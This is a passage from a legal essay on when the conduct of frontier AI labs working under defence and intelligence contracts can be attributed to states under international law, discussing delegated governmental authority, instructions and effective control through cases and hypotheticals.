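Mouratidi's comparison with arms manufacturers supports part of this objection. Employees in both industries are unlikely to take a direct part in hostilities, but their workplaces can become military targets. Mouratidi cites Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services data centres, apparently because of the company's role in American and Israeli AI-enabled targeting.

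Mouratidi sees two important differences between AI and conventional weapons, one of which is the weight of early design choices. A machine-learning model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, and developers use considerable discretion in selecting and preparing that data.

The other difference is the need for constant updating. Most models that militaries now use are "frozen", meaning they do not learn while in use and somebody has to update them by hand. Conditions in a war change quickly, so a model's performance declines without updates. Mouratidi cites a description of this work as "Sisyphean".

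Militaries have traditionally set fixed requirements and had a manufacturer deliver a product that met them. They are now moving towards buying a basic working version and developing it further with the company. Mouratidi concludes that this is closer to buying a service than a product, which makes AI companies more like military contractors.

The two differences have opposite effects on attribution. Early design choices make it harder, because a lab often makes them for all its customers, and a ministry cannot have instructed or controlled a choice the lab made before the ministry became a customer. Updating makes attribution easier, because the lab's staff keep doing new work for the state after the contract begins, often with the military's data and in response to its requests. Each update is a separate act that the state may have ordered.

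The reply to the supplier objection therefore only partly succeeds. Arms manufacturers have long sold services too, and contractors serviced weapons systems for the US military in Iraq and Afghanistan, so AI labs differ from them only in degree. A service is also not automatically attributable to the customer, as with a company that runs an army canteen. The service argument establishes that the lab continues to act after delivery, but a complaining state would still have to connect that conduct to the government.

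A more useful test is whether a state official makes a decision between the lab's work and its effect. Anthropic could not alter Claude Gov after delivery, so accepting each new version was the Pentagon's own act, and Anthropic's position was close to a manufacturer's. OpenAI, by contrast, may update the safety software around its models while the military is using them. If an update wrongly blocked a warning about a clinic, there might be no official who had approved the update. A strike on the clinic would still be the state's act, but a complaint about the update would require attributing OpenAI's conduct to the state.

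Boutin cites an argument that private companies supplying AI for government decisions should count as state actors under a US legal doctrine. A change in that doctrine would not bind an international tribunal, but it could affect what American law authorises a lab to do.

Mouratidi goes further and doubts that the traditional tools of international law are sufficient. Research on social media companies treats them as "new governors" of speech, and Mouratidi suggests studying AI companies in a similar way, as possible makers of law. The danger is that a company's own practices gradually become the accepted meaning of compliance. This may describe the labs' influence well, but it offers little to a government that wants to bring a complaint now, because an international claim needs a responsible state, and showing that a lab influences the law does not establish which state is responsible.

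### Work for the state and work for the market

Much of what a frontier lab does has no connection with its government contracts. Training a chatbot for the public does not become an act of the state just because the state's army buys a different product from the same lab. For such work, Boutin describes the state's obligations as duties of diligence, such as regulating private developers.

Commercial work can be hard to separate from work for the state, because labs sell much the same technology to everyone. A lab may train one large model for all its customers and then adapt a version for the military. Training the shared model is normally commercial work, while adapting it for the military is work for the state. If training the shared model exceeded the limit in an AI agreement, the later military version would not make that training the government's act.

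The line is less clear when the government helps shape the next shared model, as the July 2025 agreements allow the Pentagon to do. A lab might then train a larger model partly to meet the Pentagon's needs and partly to sell to businesses. The mixed purpose would not rule out attribution, but influence on a product is much weaker than an order to make it. A complaining state would need evidence about the particular training run, such as who asked for it, who paid for it and whether the lab would have done it anyway.

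It is easier to say whose act the secret training run was, because the lab carried it out under a defence contract, on its own premises, without soldiers or any engineer under military command. Even if the lab's head of research held a reserve commission, the run would still be the lab's conduct. The complaining state would have to show that the government had delegated authority to the lab, or had instructed, directed or controlled the run.

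## Delegated authority: when a lab performs a function of the state

A government that hires a private firm to guard prisoners can be responsible for how the guards treat them, even if no official tells the guards what to do. The International Law Commission uses this example in its commentary on Article 5, because hired guards may exercise public powers of detention and discipline. A complaining state has to show that the company performed a governmental function, that domestic law empowered it to do so, and that it was acting in that capacity at the time. It need not show that the government controlled the company.

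The commission says explicitly that Article 5 covers a body even if it has "an independent discretion or power to act". Maddocks concludes that a contractor's conduct could be attributable to a state that had no influence over how the company carried out the operation. The same reasoning applies to labs. OpenAI's discretion over its safety software would weaken a claim that the Pentagon controlled the software, but it would not defeat a claim under Article 5.

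Article 5 is meant to stop governments from escaping responsibility by handing public work to private bodies, an idea older than the modern contracting industry. Before a League of Nations conference in 1930, the German government argued that it made no difference whether a state policed an area itself or gave the task to an autonomous body. Article 5 can cover a wholly private lab and exclude a state-owned one, although the commission expected private companies to qualify only "in special cases".

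### What counts as a governmental function

International law has no agreed definition of a governmental function. Several governments complained about this during the drafting, but the International Law Commission chose not to define the term. It wrote that, beyond a certain limit, what counts as governmental depends on a society's "history and traditions".

Maddocks finds only one of the four factors in the commission's commentary really helpful, which is the content of the powers. A government can confer the same power by statute or by contract, so the method is little guide to the function. Purpose is a loose guide because schools and postal services also serve the public. Accountability can even mislead. Maddocks quotes a book in which Tonkin argues that the case for attribution is strongest when a government authorises a contractor's work and then fails to hold the company accountable.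 *States' International Obligations to Control Private Military & Security Companies* (2009), an earlier work by Tonkin, argued that the traditional law of states could still regulate this industry.

Maddocks proposes five questions, to be put to each of a company's tasks separately:

1. Is the function governmental by its nature, as law enforcement and offensive combat are?
2. Does a private company need the government's authorisation to perform it, so that it could not lawfully do the same work for a private client?
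3. In what context does the company perform it? This includes the location, the link to military or other governmental activity, the people who benefit, and any tools or information the state supplies.
4. Does the work involve greater powers than ordinary citizens have, such as a power to restrain or regulate other people?
5. Does the company do the work in the public interest?

The nature of the function alone, or the state's authorisation alone, may be enough to make a lab's work governmental. If neither applies, the work may still be governmental because of its context, the powers involved or its public purpose.

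The authorisation question comes from the law of state immunity, which shields a state's sovereign acts from foreign courts but leaves its commercial acts open to challenge. James Crawford, who led the commission's work on the Articles in its final years, wanted to use the same distinction for attribution. The British government doubted that principles developed for immunity would necessarily suit the law of state responsibility. The question is often easy to answer in practice. A company may collect information from public sources for any client, but it generally needs state authority to gather intelligence by intrusive methods.

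Needing a permit does not by itself make private conduct an exercise of governmental authority. Under the commission's commentary, domestic law must authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority. In 2011 several governments began to let merchant ships carry armed guards against Somali pirates. Maddocks argues that these guards exercised governmental authority because private individuals could not use weapons to protect such a ship without permission. That argument goes too far, because a shipowner who hires guards to protect cargo has permission to do something private. The distinction would matter if governments began to license large AI training runs, since a licensed lab would still be training a model for itself.

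Context can turn ordinary work into governmental work. In two immunity cases, English courts treated medical care and teaching for American personnel at US air bases in Britain as sovereign activities, although private hospitals and schools provide the same services. Maddocks applies this reasoning to computer networks. Maintaining a network is normally commercial work, but maintaining and defending the one behind a country's air defences is probably governmental.

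### Wide and narrow readings

Lawyers disagree most about support work. Maddocks reports that Tonkin reads "governmental" widely, so that it could cover many services contractors provide to troops or officials in a conflict zone, depending on the facts. Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail's 2013 book *Privatizing War* excludes logistics, catering, reconstruction and deliveries, even when an army in the field depends on them. A model that orders spare parts for a brigade at war might therefore be performing a governmental function on Tonkin's reading, but not on Cameron and Chetail's.

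Maddocks leans towards the wide reading, partly because support staff in recent wars have been drawn into the fighting. In Fallujah in 2004, for example, attackers killed four Blackwater employees who were collecting non-military equipment. But danger is a poor guide to whether work is governmental, since a cook who comes under fire is still not exercising state power. Cameron and Chetail's line is easier to defend, because Article 5 is about governmental authority and much of the work an army needs involves none.

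In 2010, a UN working group on mercenaries produced one of two official lists that try to identify the core functions of a state. It included combat, taking prisoners, espionage, intelligence, police powers such as arrest and interrogation, and the transfer of knowledge with military, security or policing applications. That last item could cover embedded engineers who teach soldiers to use a model, but it is hard to see what state power the engineers exercise by teaching software. The working group is a body of experts, so its list is weaker evidence of the law than a text that governments have agreed.

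The United States defined the same idea for its own procurement in a 2011 policy letter, which described an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The letter's 24 examples include combat, security work that could easily turn into combat, and the direction and control of intelligence operations. The UN working group listed intelligence without limiting it to direction and control. Under the American definition, a lab could therefore analyse intelligence for an agency without performing an inherently governmental function, as long as officials directed the operation. The letter limits what American agencies may outsource. It does not bind an international tribunal, but it would still be useful evidence against the United States, which could hardly deny that a function on its own list is governmental.

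*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands*, the 2026 article that blames the courts' control tests for contractors' impunity, proposes an "inherent-to-state" standard. A state would be responsible for a military contractor whenever it hired the company for functions that are "inherent and exclusive to governments". The article argues that this is already customary law under Article 5. The standard would work well against a state that hired a company to fight and then did not direct it. It would be less useful against labs, because analysing data and training models are not "exclusive" to governments. Private companies do both for many kinds of customers.

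### How outsourcing can shrink the category

The International Law Commission describes the functions covered by Article 5 as ones "normally exercised by State organs", and the Montreux Document explains them similarly. But as governments hire companies for more of their work, state organs normally do less of it. In 1971 Roberto Ago, who was then leading the commission's work on the subject, gave public transport and postal communications as examples of public tasks. Maddocks thinks lawyers are unlikely to call them governmental today. A state could therefore reduce its responsibility by outsourcing a function for long enough, which is what Article 5 is supposed to prevent.

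Exempting states from responsibility for public functions they delegate could also treat similar states unequally. Ago thought it would be "absurd" if one state were responsible for a public function because its own officials performed it, while another escaped responsibility because it used a separate institution.

AI could speed up this shrinkage. If companies' models came to sort most intercepted messages, a government could argue that its organs no longer normally did that work. Maddocks's five questions are meant to avoid this by applying to every state, however much it outsources. They only partly succeed, because the authorisation question still depends on domestic law. Many states prohibit companies from "hacking back", or breaking into an attacker's network in response to an attack. If a state legalised it for everyone, the answer to that question would change even though the activity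 had not.

A tribunal could reduce the problem by describing what the function does to people. "Running a text classifier" sounds commercial, and state organs may never have done it, but the same work can be described as "deciding whose messages an intelligence agency reads", which is an old function of the state whether a clerk or a model does it. In many disputes about AI, the choice of description may determine whether Article 5 applies.

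### Whether a contract is enough

Article 5 requires that the company be "empowered by the law of that State", and a contract is not a law. But the International Law Commission writes of security firms "contracted to act as prison guards", which suggests that a contract can be enough. Crawford argues that if the state lawfully confers the function by a public contract, the law that permits the contract is the empowering law. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, also accept contracts as a way to empower a company. Their examples are private firms hired for national cyber defence and internet providers legally required to carry out surveillance.

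The British government can sign contracts under its executive powers without a specific statute, while other states need legislation. In either system, a contract with a lab can satisfy Article 5 if the government had the legal power to sign it.

How much detail the contract needs is less clear. The commission's commentary requires specific authorisation, but Crawford did not think the law had to define the company's role exhaustively. Maddocks agrees, because few delegations would otherwise be detailed enough. In her view, a contract for guards should specify whom or what they protect, what equipment they may use and whether they may use force, but it need not set out their daily patrols. A comparable AI contract would identify the public task, the data the lab may use and the decisions its staff or system may make, but could omit the model's settings.

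The published terms of the American AI contracts do not clearly meet this standard. The phrase "any lawful use" describes what the military may do with a model and gives the lab no public task. The July 2025 agreements and OpenAI's clause on embedded engineers do not clearly give the lab a public task either, and a state bringing a complaint could not assume that the redacted terms do.

American law bans contracting out inherently governmental functions, so the United States could argue that a lab's work was not governmental or, if it was, that no contract could lawfully have delegated it. If a tribunal accepted both arguments, Article 5 would hardly ever apply to American contractors.

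Maddocks would hold a state responsible even if it delegated a public function in breach of its own law. She reasons that a state that outsources the work has either interpreted its law to allow the delegation or knowingly departed from it. Her main example is the Shabbiha, a Syrian militia that the government armed and used against protesters in 2011. The government apparently empowered the militia with money, guns and security clearances but had no legal basis for doing so. On a strict reading, Article 5 would not cover the militia, so a government would gain by delegating illegally.

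Maddocks's view that customary law does not require a domestic legal basis has some support. In the *Zafiro* case of 1925, a tribunal held the United States responsible for the crew of a merchant ship that served as a navy supply vessel, because of the nature and purpose of the ship's service. Ago's 1971 draft did not require empowerment by law. The International Court of Justice left out domestic law when it mentioned Article 5 in 2005 and 2007, as did the ICRC in its study of customary humanitarian law.

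The evidence on the other side is stronger. The court's remarks were brief, and it rejected attribution on both occasions. Japan proposed deleting the reference to domestic law from the draft, but the commission kept it, partly because it thought Article 8 would deal with people who act for a state without legal authority. Chen and colleagues still treat a grant of authority under domestic law as necessary. A complaining state should therefore look for a valid legal basis first. If it finds only an unlawful contract, it can still argue that the government that signed the contract may not use its own illegality as a defence.

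Even on Maddocks's reading, the state must do something to empower the company. If officials know that a company is hacking back and do nothing, the state may have breached its own duty to prevent harm, but it has not delegated any authority. Active help is harder to classify. In 2013 the cybersecurity firm Mandiant publicly blamed China for espionage, reportedly using intelligence from the US government. Maddocks thinks that the more a company depends on such help, the more likely it is that the state has empowered it. The same would apply to a lab that traced foreign hackers among its users and publicly accused their government.

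Companies also ask judges for permission to take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Microsoft took down six before it began working with the US government on such operations. A judge is part of the state, so permission could count as empowerment. But American police need a court's approval for the same operations, which suggests that the judge is checking the use of a power rather than delegating it. Maddocks leaves the question open.

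### Labs behind another contractor

A lab often supplies a government through another company. An agency might hire a software firm, which runs the lab's model on a third company's cloud. If the agency's contract allows the software firm to subcontract the public task, Maddocks thinks the subcontractor's conduct may be attributable to the state. The lab does not need its own contract with the agency, as long as an unbroken line of authority leads back to the state.

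The state's responsibility is less clear if the contract gives no right to subcontract. In Maddocks's example, a state authorises one contractor to operate military equipment, and that contractor passes part of the job to another company without the state's consent. The state has not directly empowered the second company. It has a good defence if it stops the arrangement as soon as it finds out, and a much weaker one if it knowingly lets it continue.

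For labs, the scope of the subcontract matters just as much. Suppose the software firm hires the lab to operate a surveillance system for the agency, and the lab's staff decide which alerts to send. The lab is then performing part of the agency's function. If the software firm only buys access to a general model that thousands of other businesses also use, the lab is a supplier, like the firm's electricity company, and is not exercising delegated authority even if the software firm is.

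A government could avoid doubt by listing the approved subcontractors and their tasks. The list would help it supervise them, but would also give a complaining state better evidence. If the government leaves the supply chain vague, it may find attribution easier to contest, particularly if it can plausibly say it did not know which lab's model the software firm had chosen.

### Acting for the state at the time

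Even a properly empowered company acts for the state only some of the time. If a contractor guards a military base and also a nearby mining company, only its work at the base can be attributed to the state. Maddocks gives a similar example of a firm that defends military networks and also sells security to private clients. If a lab runs one system for an intelligence agency and another for a bank, only its work for the agency could be attributed to the state.

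Whether a lab's conduct is attributable to the state depends on the particular act. *Arbitrating attribution* (Hailes, 2026) finds that investment tribunals have wrongly applied the attribution rules to general conduct. Making the same mistake with a lab would mean treating everything it does as state conduct because it holds one sensitive contract.

Employees can also step outside their public role. If engineers who investigate cyberattacks for the state use their skills for unrelated cybercrime, their crimes are not attributable to the state. But if they exceed their instructions while doing the assigned work, Article 7 still attributes their conduct to the state. On this basis, Maddocks attributes both the contractors' abuses at Abu Ghraib and the Nisour Square killings to the United States. She is persuasive that the contractors acted in a public capacity, since the interrogators and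 guards were at work when they committed the abuses, but this does not settle whether American law had empowered them.

AI services raise a problem that security guards do not, because a lab can serve all its customers with a single action. Suppose a lab updates a model that both a government agency and a bank use, and the update causes the agency's system to accuse innocent people. The lab made the update as a commercial act for all its customers, so it would be difficult to say that it acted in a public capacity. If the lab's staff had instead adjusted the settings of the agency's own system, they would have been doing the agency's work.

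### A lab that sorts intercepted communications

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts foreign calls and messages, and a lab runs a model that selects which of them human analysts will see. The lab's staff operate the system from the lab's own data centre. The agency's government has signed an AI agreement that requires a person to approve any decision by a model to put a foreign official under closer surveillance. One weekend, the lab's staff switch off the approval step to clear a backlog, without telling the agency. The model then selects several ministers of another country for closer surveillance.

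Applying Maddocks's questions requires first separating the lab's tasks. The agency intercepted the messages, so the interception is its own act under Article 4. Training the underlying model and maintaining the servers are support tasks. The complaint is about sorting the messages and selecting people for surveillance.

This looks like a governmental function by nature. Maddocks includes gathering and analysing intelligence among inherently governmental activities, at least in military operations, and the UN working group also lists intelligence. The American definition covers only the direction and control of intelligence operations, so the United States could argue that sorting messages is only assistance. That argument is weaker if the system chooses which ministers to watch, because choosing targets is a large part of directing surveillance.

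On authorisation, the lab can do this work only because a state agency has the power to intercept foreign ministers' calls and share them with it. The lab could point out that businesses use the same technology to sort their own email, but a private client could not normally intercept such calls and lawfully hand them to a lab. On Maddocks's approach, the lab's reliance on the agency's power may be enough to make the function governmental.

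The context supports the same conclusion. The data centre's location matters little, since the lab could do the work from anywhere. But the work is very closely tied to governmental activity, the agency is the only customer that benefits, and it supplies the messages and the information about whom it is looking for.

The lab's staff also have greater powers than ordinary citizens, because they are allowed to handle private communications that others are not. They cannot arrest or restrain anyone, so they have less power than prison guards. If everyone the model selected automatically went on a no-fly list, the comparison with the guards would be much closer.

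The public interest in national security does little to show that the lab's work is a function of the state, because many ordinary services are also in the public interest. Hailes lists confusion about the public interest among the mistakes tribunals have made in attributing companies' conduct to states.

Together, the answers make a strong case that the lab performed a governmental function. Empowerment would depend on the contract, which would have to give the lab access to the messages and the task of sorting them. Domestic law would also have to allow the agency to sign such a contract. Obtaining a secret contract might be the complaining state's hardest task. The staff were clearly acting in their public capacity, since they were running the agency's system when they switched off the approval step. The breach would therefore probably be attributable to the state, even though nobody at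 the agency ordered it or knew about it.

If the agency's own employees had switched off the approval step, Article 4 would attribute their conduct to the agency's state, and the complaining state would not need Article 5.

### Other work that labs do for governments

The table shows whether five other kinds of work would likely count as governmental functions, assuming that the lab's own staff do the work. Attributing the lab's conduct to the state would still require showing that the law empowered the lab to perform the function and that the lab was acting in that capacity.

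| Work | Governmental function? | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying targets in an armed conflict | Yes | Partly, if officers choose the targets and the lab only supplies analysis |
| Offensive cyber operations | Yes | Little for carrying out an attack, more for writing the tools |
| Evaluating AI models for the government | Usually no | Yes, if the results have legal force or the tests rely on state secrets |
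| Running office assistants | No | Only in or near military operations |
| Training a general model | No | Yes, if the state orders a model for military use alone or reserves such training to itself |

Target identification is the clearest military case. Maddocks treats analysing intelligence and operating military equipment as governmental functions when contractors perform them in support of operations, because they directly affect the fighting. Selecting or ranking people as targets would therefore be governmental when a lab's staff do it, even if an officer makes the final choice.

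Maddocks also counts a cyber operation as governmental if it damages a target's systems or stops them from working. Applying the authorisation question leads to the same conclusion wherever the law prohibits private hacking. Selling software is different. As an example of a commercial sale, Maddocks cites the roughly $775,000 the FBI spent on spying tools from the Italian company Hacking Team. A lab that finds a software flaw and sells the government a program to exploit it is more like Hacking Team. If the lab's engineers then run the program against a foreign network, they are carrying out the cyber operation themselves.

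Evaluation is the closest case. Any company can pay an outside expert to test a model, so testing alone is not governmental. The risk forecasts that labs must give the Pentagon under the July 2025 agreements are the same kind of expert advice. Testing does become governmental if the government gives the evaluator legal power to demand access to other companies' models or to block their release. The evaluator would then be regulating others, and the International Law Commission had bodies with regulatory functions in mind when it drafted Article 5. Tests that use classified weapons information fall in between, because the state supplies material that no private client could.

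An AI assistant that drafts letters for a ministry is an ordinary commercial service. Tonkin's wide reading might cover the same assistant at a headquarters in a war zone, especially if it drafted orders. On Cameron and Chetail's narrower reading, drafting routine correspondence would be more like catering than combat.

Training a general model is the hardest of the five to call governmental, because private companies do it for their own customers and need no delegated state power. The secret training run is easier to call governmental than most, because the lab carried it out under a defence contract. If the ministry also supplied classified data and was to be the only user, Maddocks's contextual factors would favour attribution. But companies have long developed weapons for governments, and she treats the supply of military equipment as commercial. A state could make advanced training a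 governmental function by reserving it to itself in law and delegating it to a lab, as it might in a national AI project. Without such a law, Article 5 is a weak basis for attributing the secret training run to the state, and the complaining state would need evidence that the government instructed, directed or controlled it.

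## Instructions, direction and control: when contract terms work as orders

Article 8 suits a claim about the secret training run better than Article 5 does, because conduct on a state's instructions need not involve governmental activity, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. The link between the state and the private actor also needs no basis in domestic law, according to Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility*. Training a general model may be ordinary commercial work, but a particular run can still be an act of the state if a ministry told the lab to carry it out.

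### Three separate links

The commission's commentary does not define instructions, direction or control, and it mostly discusses direction and control together, as many lawyers do. Mačák argues from the drafting history that all three are separate. Roberto Ago's 1974 draft covered only people "acting on behalf of" a state. In 1998 James Crawford proposed "instructions" or "direction and control" instead, and the commission's drafting committee changed the "and" to "or" so that nobody would have to prove both direction and control.

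On Mačák's reading, a state gives instructions when it decides on an act and tells a private body to do it. Direction is a longer relationship in which the state guides a subordinate without ordering every step. Control means the state determines how a particular operation begins, proceeds and ends.

Direction is the least studied of the three. Mačák borrows a test from a 2005 ruling by the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which expected most cases of a government directing a private body to involve "some form of threat or inducement". Mačák's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Most observers suspect the United States and Israel, although neither has officially acknowledged it. Teams of programmers, some of them under contract, reportedly wrote the worm in pieces and probably knew nothing of the larger project.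 The guidance they received was probably too continuous to count as instructions and too distant to count as control.

A lab that develops prototypes with the Pentagon for several years might be in a similar position. But payment is an inducement, so if inducement were enough, every supplier would count as directed by the state. Mačák avoids this by also requiring that the private body be subordinate to the state. Threats are better evidence of subordination than payment is. If a lab retrained its model after a threat like the one Defense Secretary Hegseth made to Anthropic, a foreign government could argue that the Pentagon had directed the retraining.

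Instructions are usually the most promising link when there is a contract. Mačák calls them arguably the most stringent of the three, because the state must have asked for the conduct in question, but a signed contract may record that request. Tonkin (2009), in *States’ International Obligations to Control Private Military & Security Companies*, adds that once a state has given an instruction, it need not supervise the company at all for Article 8 to apply. If the company accepts the instruction and carries it out, that can be enough to show that it was subordinate to the state for that task.

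### Paid agents and rebels in Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) dealt with two groups that the United States financed in the same war. The smaller group, made up of Latin American agents, mined Nicaragua's harbours in early 1984 on a US agency's instructions and with American supervision and logistical help. The court attributed the mining to the United States, along with other operations by these agents that US personnel had helped to plan, direct and support.

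The larger group was the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States financed, trained and equipped them. The court held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in that support, and in choosing targets and planning the whole campaign, would not make the contras' abuses attributable to the United States. The contras could have committed those abuses without American control, so Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. The United States remained responsible for its own support of the contras.

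The difference is that the agents carried out a defined job for American officials, while the contras fought their own war with American help. Both groups received money, so that does not explain the difference. Like the contras, a frontier lab has its own leaders and aims, and it depends far less on the Pentagon than they did on the United States. But it also accepts defined jobs under contract, and for those it may be in the agents' position. A complaining state should therefore focus first on the job the lab was given and less on how much of the lab's revenue comes from the government.

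### What effective control means for a contractor

In 2007 the International Court of Justice repeated that the state must have had effective control of each operation in which a violation occurred. For military contractors, Tonkin argues, general control over a company through its finances, training or equipment is not enough. She considers the same kinds of control much better evidence when the state exercises them over a single operation. A hiring state usually chooses the job, pays for it and sets its goals. It may also specify the training and equipment, with penalties if the company falls short. Tonkin thinks such a detailed contract "would go a long way" towards effective control.

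Where the contract leaves the company more discretion, Tonkin looks at how officials manage the work. American contracts generally name a contracting officer to administer them, and the officer's military representative may discuss the details with the contractor every day. Some commanders can also add jobs to an existing contract through task orders. Tonkin believes that the contract and these arrangements would together meet the test if officials used the arrangements effectively.

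Much then depends on what counts as one operation, which the court did not define. Tonkin would treat a contract for one activity in one area over a fairly limited time as a single operation, but might divide the broad combat contracts of Executive Outcomes and Sandline into several. On that approach, a training run could be one operation, while a five-year development agreement would contain many.

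Tonkin probably gives the contract's terms too much weight. A state may never use its right to impose penalties or terminate the contract. In 1986 the court did not accept that America's ability to cut off aid gave it control over the contras, and the Montreux Document requires the "actual exercise" of control. CACI's contract placed its interrogators under the Army's direction and control, yet the Army often left them unsupervised. Day-to-day management is therefore better evidence of control than a penalty clause.

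In an example from Chen and colleagues that is closer to AI, a state secretly hires a software company to put malicious code into a program that is widely used abroad, oversees the production and makes sure the program reaches the intended targets. Officials would have similar control over a training run if they approved the design, followed the run's progress and decided whether it should continue. They would not have controlled the run if they only took delivery of the finished model.

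A looser test, "overall control", would not help much with labs. In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that supporting a group and helping to plan its operations could be enough for organised armed groups. A lab is not an armed group, and the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007.

Mačák warns that if the strict test were relaxed, governments could more easily make unfounded accusations against their rivals and so escalate a dispute. The same danger would exist under an AI agreement, because governments would probably suspect each other's labs of secret training whether or not it was happening.

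### How specific an instruction must be

Tonkin argues that a general instruction is enough if it authorises wrongful conduct. Tonkin's example, taken from Hoppe, is an order to "get the prisoner to talk by any means necessary", which permits torture without naming a method. Similarly, if a contract prescribed interrogation methods that amounted to torture, the state would not have to repeat the instruction for each prisoner.

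Vague orders that look lawful are harder to judge. Tonkin imagines a guard ordered to shoot anyone who approaches looking "suspicious". The guard might take this to mean only people who look like fighters, or as permission to shoot at almost anyone. Mačák would make a state bear the risk of instructions it left vague on purpose, but would still look for evidence that the state was willing to authorise the unlawful act.

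Encouragement does not count as an instruction. Before militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, Ayatollah Khomeini had called on young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel. The International Court of Justice held that this general call did not authorise the seizure. By the same reasoning, a minister who urges the country's labs to overtake a foreign rival has not instructed any of them to break an AI agreement, even if the minister is pleased when one does.

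The table applies these points to four terms that might appear in a government's dealings with a lab.

| Term | What it requires of the lab | Value as proof of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of work (the contract's description of the job) | The work described | High if it describes the forbidden act, low if it describes only a result |
| Task order (an order for one job under an existing contract) | That job | Often the highest, because an official asked for that particular job |
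| Required model behaviour, such as rarely refusing requests | Building or adjusting the model to behave that way | High for the adjustment, low for what users later do with the model |
| "Any lawful use" | No particular work | Very low |

A statement of work can be decisive if it defines the task clearly. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that the CIA had hired Blackwater contractors in 2004 for a secret programme to find and kill al-Qaeda leaders. Tonkin could not tell whether their job was to capture or kill people or only to help with training and surveillance. A contract to kill would certainly be an instruction under Article 8, but a contract for surveillance would not by itself make an unauthorised killing the state's act.

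The Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, which is an example of a required behaviour. If a lab retrained its model to comply with such a term, it would be acting on the state's instructions. The retraining would be wrongful only if the state had an obligation about how models are built, such as a promise to keep certain safeguards in place. If soldiers then used the model to plan an unlawful strike, the strike would be the state's own act in any case.

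An "any lawful use" term excludes unlawful uses, so it is hard to read as an order to break the law. But officials can give separate instructions while the contract is in force. If an officer tells an embedded engineer to connect the model to a database of intercepted calls, the complaining state should look for a record of that conversation.

### Buying an outcome

Governments often pay for a result and let the supplier decide how to achieve it. A ministry might order a model that detects intrusions within a minute and leave the training method to the lab. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Boyle* between a helicopter hatch that the government had designed in detail and an air conditioner for which it specified only the cooling capacity.

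Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private body does not generally take on the risk that the body will carry them out unlawfully. The rule is sensible because, without it, a government that ordered army uniforms would be responsible under Article 8 if the manufacturer secretly used forced labour to sew them.

The rule is less convincing where the supplier can achieve the result only by forbidden means. If an AI agreement limits the size of training runs, and a ministry orders a model that plainly needs a run twice the limit, the ministry has in substance ordered that run. A tribunal would want evidence that the officials understood this, and the lab's proposal might provide it. If the lab stated the planned size in its proposal and the ministry accepted the proposal, the size became part of the order. The claim would be much weaker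 if the lab promised only a certain performance, because training methods improve quickly and the ministry could say that it expected the lab to find a more efficient one.

State-owned companies are a partial exception. The commission cites cases in which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran because the government had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. An owner can replace a company's managers to make it comply, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

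### When a contractor exceeds its orders

Military contractors have often done things their contracts did not allow. Whether the hiring state is responsible for those acts depends on which link between it and the contractor the complaining state can prove.

| Basis of the claim | Is the conduct attributable if the company disobeyed lawful orders? |
|---|---|
| Instructions (Article 8) | Generally not, unless the conduct was incidental to the mission |
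| Effective control (Article 8) | Yes, if the company was still under the state's control |
| Delegated authority (Articles 5 and 7) | Yes, if the company was acting in its public capacity |

To decide whether conduct falls within a state's instructions, the commission asks whether it was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". Tonkin finds this test of little help when the instructions were vague. Blackwater's contracts authorised its guards to use only defensive force. But a report to the US House of Representatives found that the guards were involved in an average of 1.4 shooting incidents a week from 2005 to 2007, and that they fired first in more than 80 per cent of them.

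An unprovoked shooting, considered alone, went beyond the guards' mission. But if guards fire first almost every week and the government keeps employing them, it is hard to argue that such shootings are not part of the job. The commission makes the related point that officials' repeated misconduct is harder to dismiss as private when the state knew or should have known of it. A ministry that knew its lab regularly ignored a limit in the contract would also find it hard to rely on that limit.

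The rule for delegated authority is stricter because governments hardly ever authorise abuse in a contract, so claims under Article 5 would almost always fail if disobedience were a defence. But the contractor must still be acting in a public capacity. Tonkin contrasts a guard who commits a crime off duty and out of uniform with one who shoots a woman while walking home from work, still in uniform and carrying a state-issued weapon. Only the shooting would probably be attributable to the state. For a lab's staff, government passwords and access to classified systems would be comparable to the uniform and the weapon.

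Tonkin advises hiring states to put detailed, lawful rules into their contracts and to give clear, lawful orders in the field. This protects a state well against a claim based on instructions but less well against one based on control, because Tonkin also treats a detailed contract as evidence of control, and a state in effective control is responsible even when the company disobeys. Under Article 8, a government may be safest if it writes careful rules and then leaves the company alone. This is a poor incentive, although such a government may breach a separate duty to supervise its contractor.

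### A cyber defence contract and a foreign network

Suppose a ministry hires a lab to adapt a model for cyber defence. The contract requires the lab to find and repair weaknesses in the government's own networks and forbids it to enter anyone else's. The lab's staff trace an intrusion to a server in another country, use the model to break into that server, and copy its files.

Under Article 8, the other country would probably lose, because the ministry's instructions were lawful and the break-in clearly went beyond them. Mačák reaches the same conclusion about a case in which a state hires a company for a one-off security check of its networks and the company's employees use their access to attack another state.

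The country might win under Article 5. If the lab only adapted the software, its work was commercial and the claim would fail. But if the law and the contract also gave its staff the job of defending the government's networks, they may have been exercising delegated authority when they broke in. The ban on entering other networks would then be no defence. The ministry could answer that the staff had stopped acting in a public capacity, which would be a stronger argument if they had been looking for secrets to sell than if they had been pursuing the intruder.

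A different instruction could also change the result under Article 8. If the ministry had issued a task order to "stop the intrusions at their source by any means necessary", with a list of foreign servers, the break-in would be attributable to the state even if the lab's work was purely commercial. An order to "identify the intruders" would be less clear, since the staff could have tried to do this from the ministry's own records. But if the ministry had previously accepted reports that could only have come from break-ins, it would have known how the lab understood such orders.

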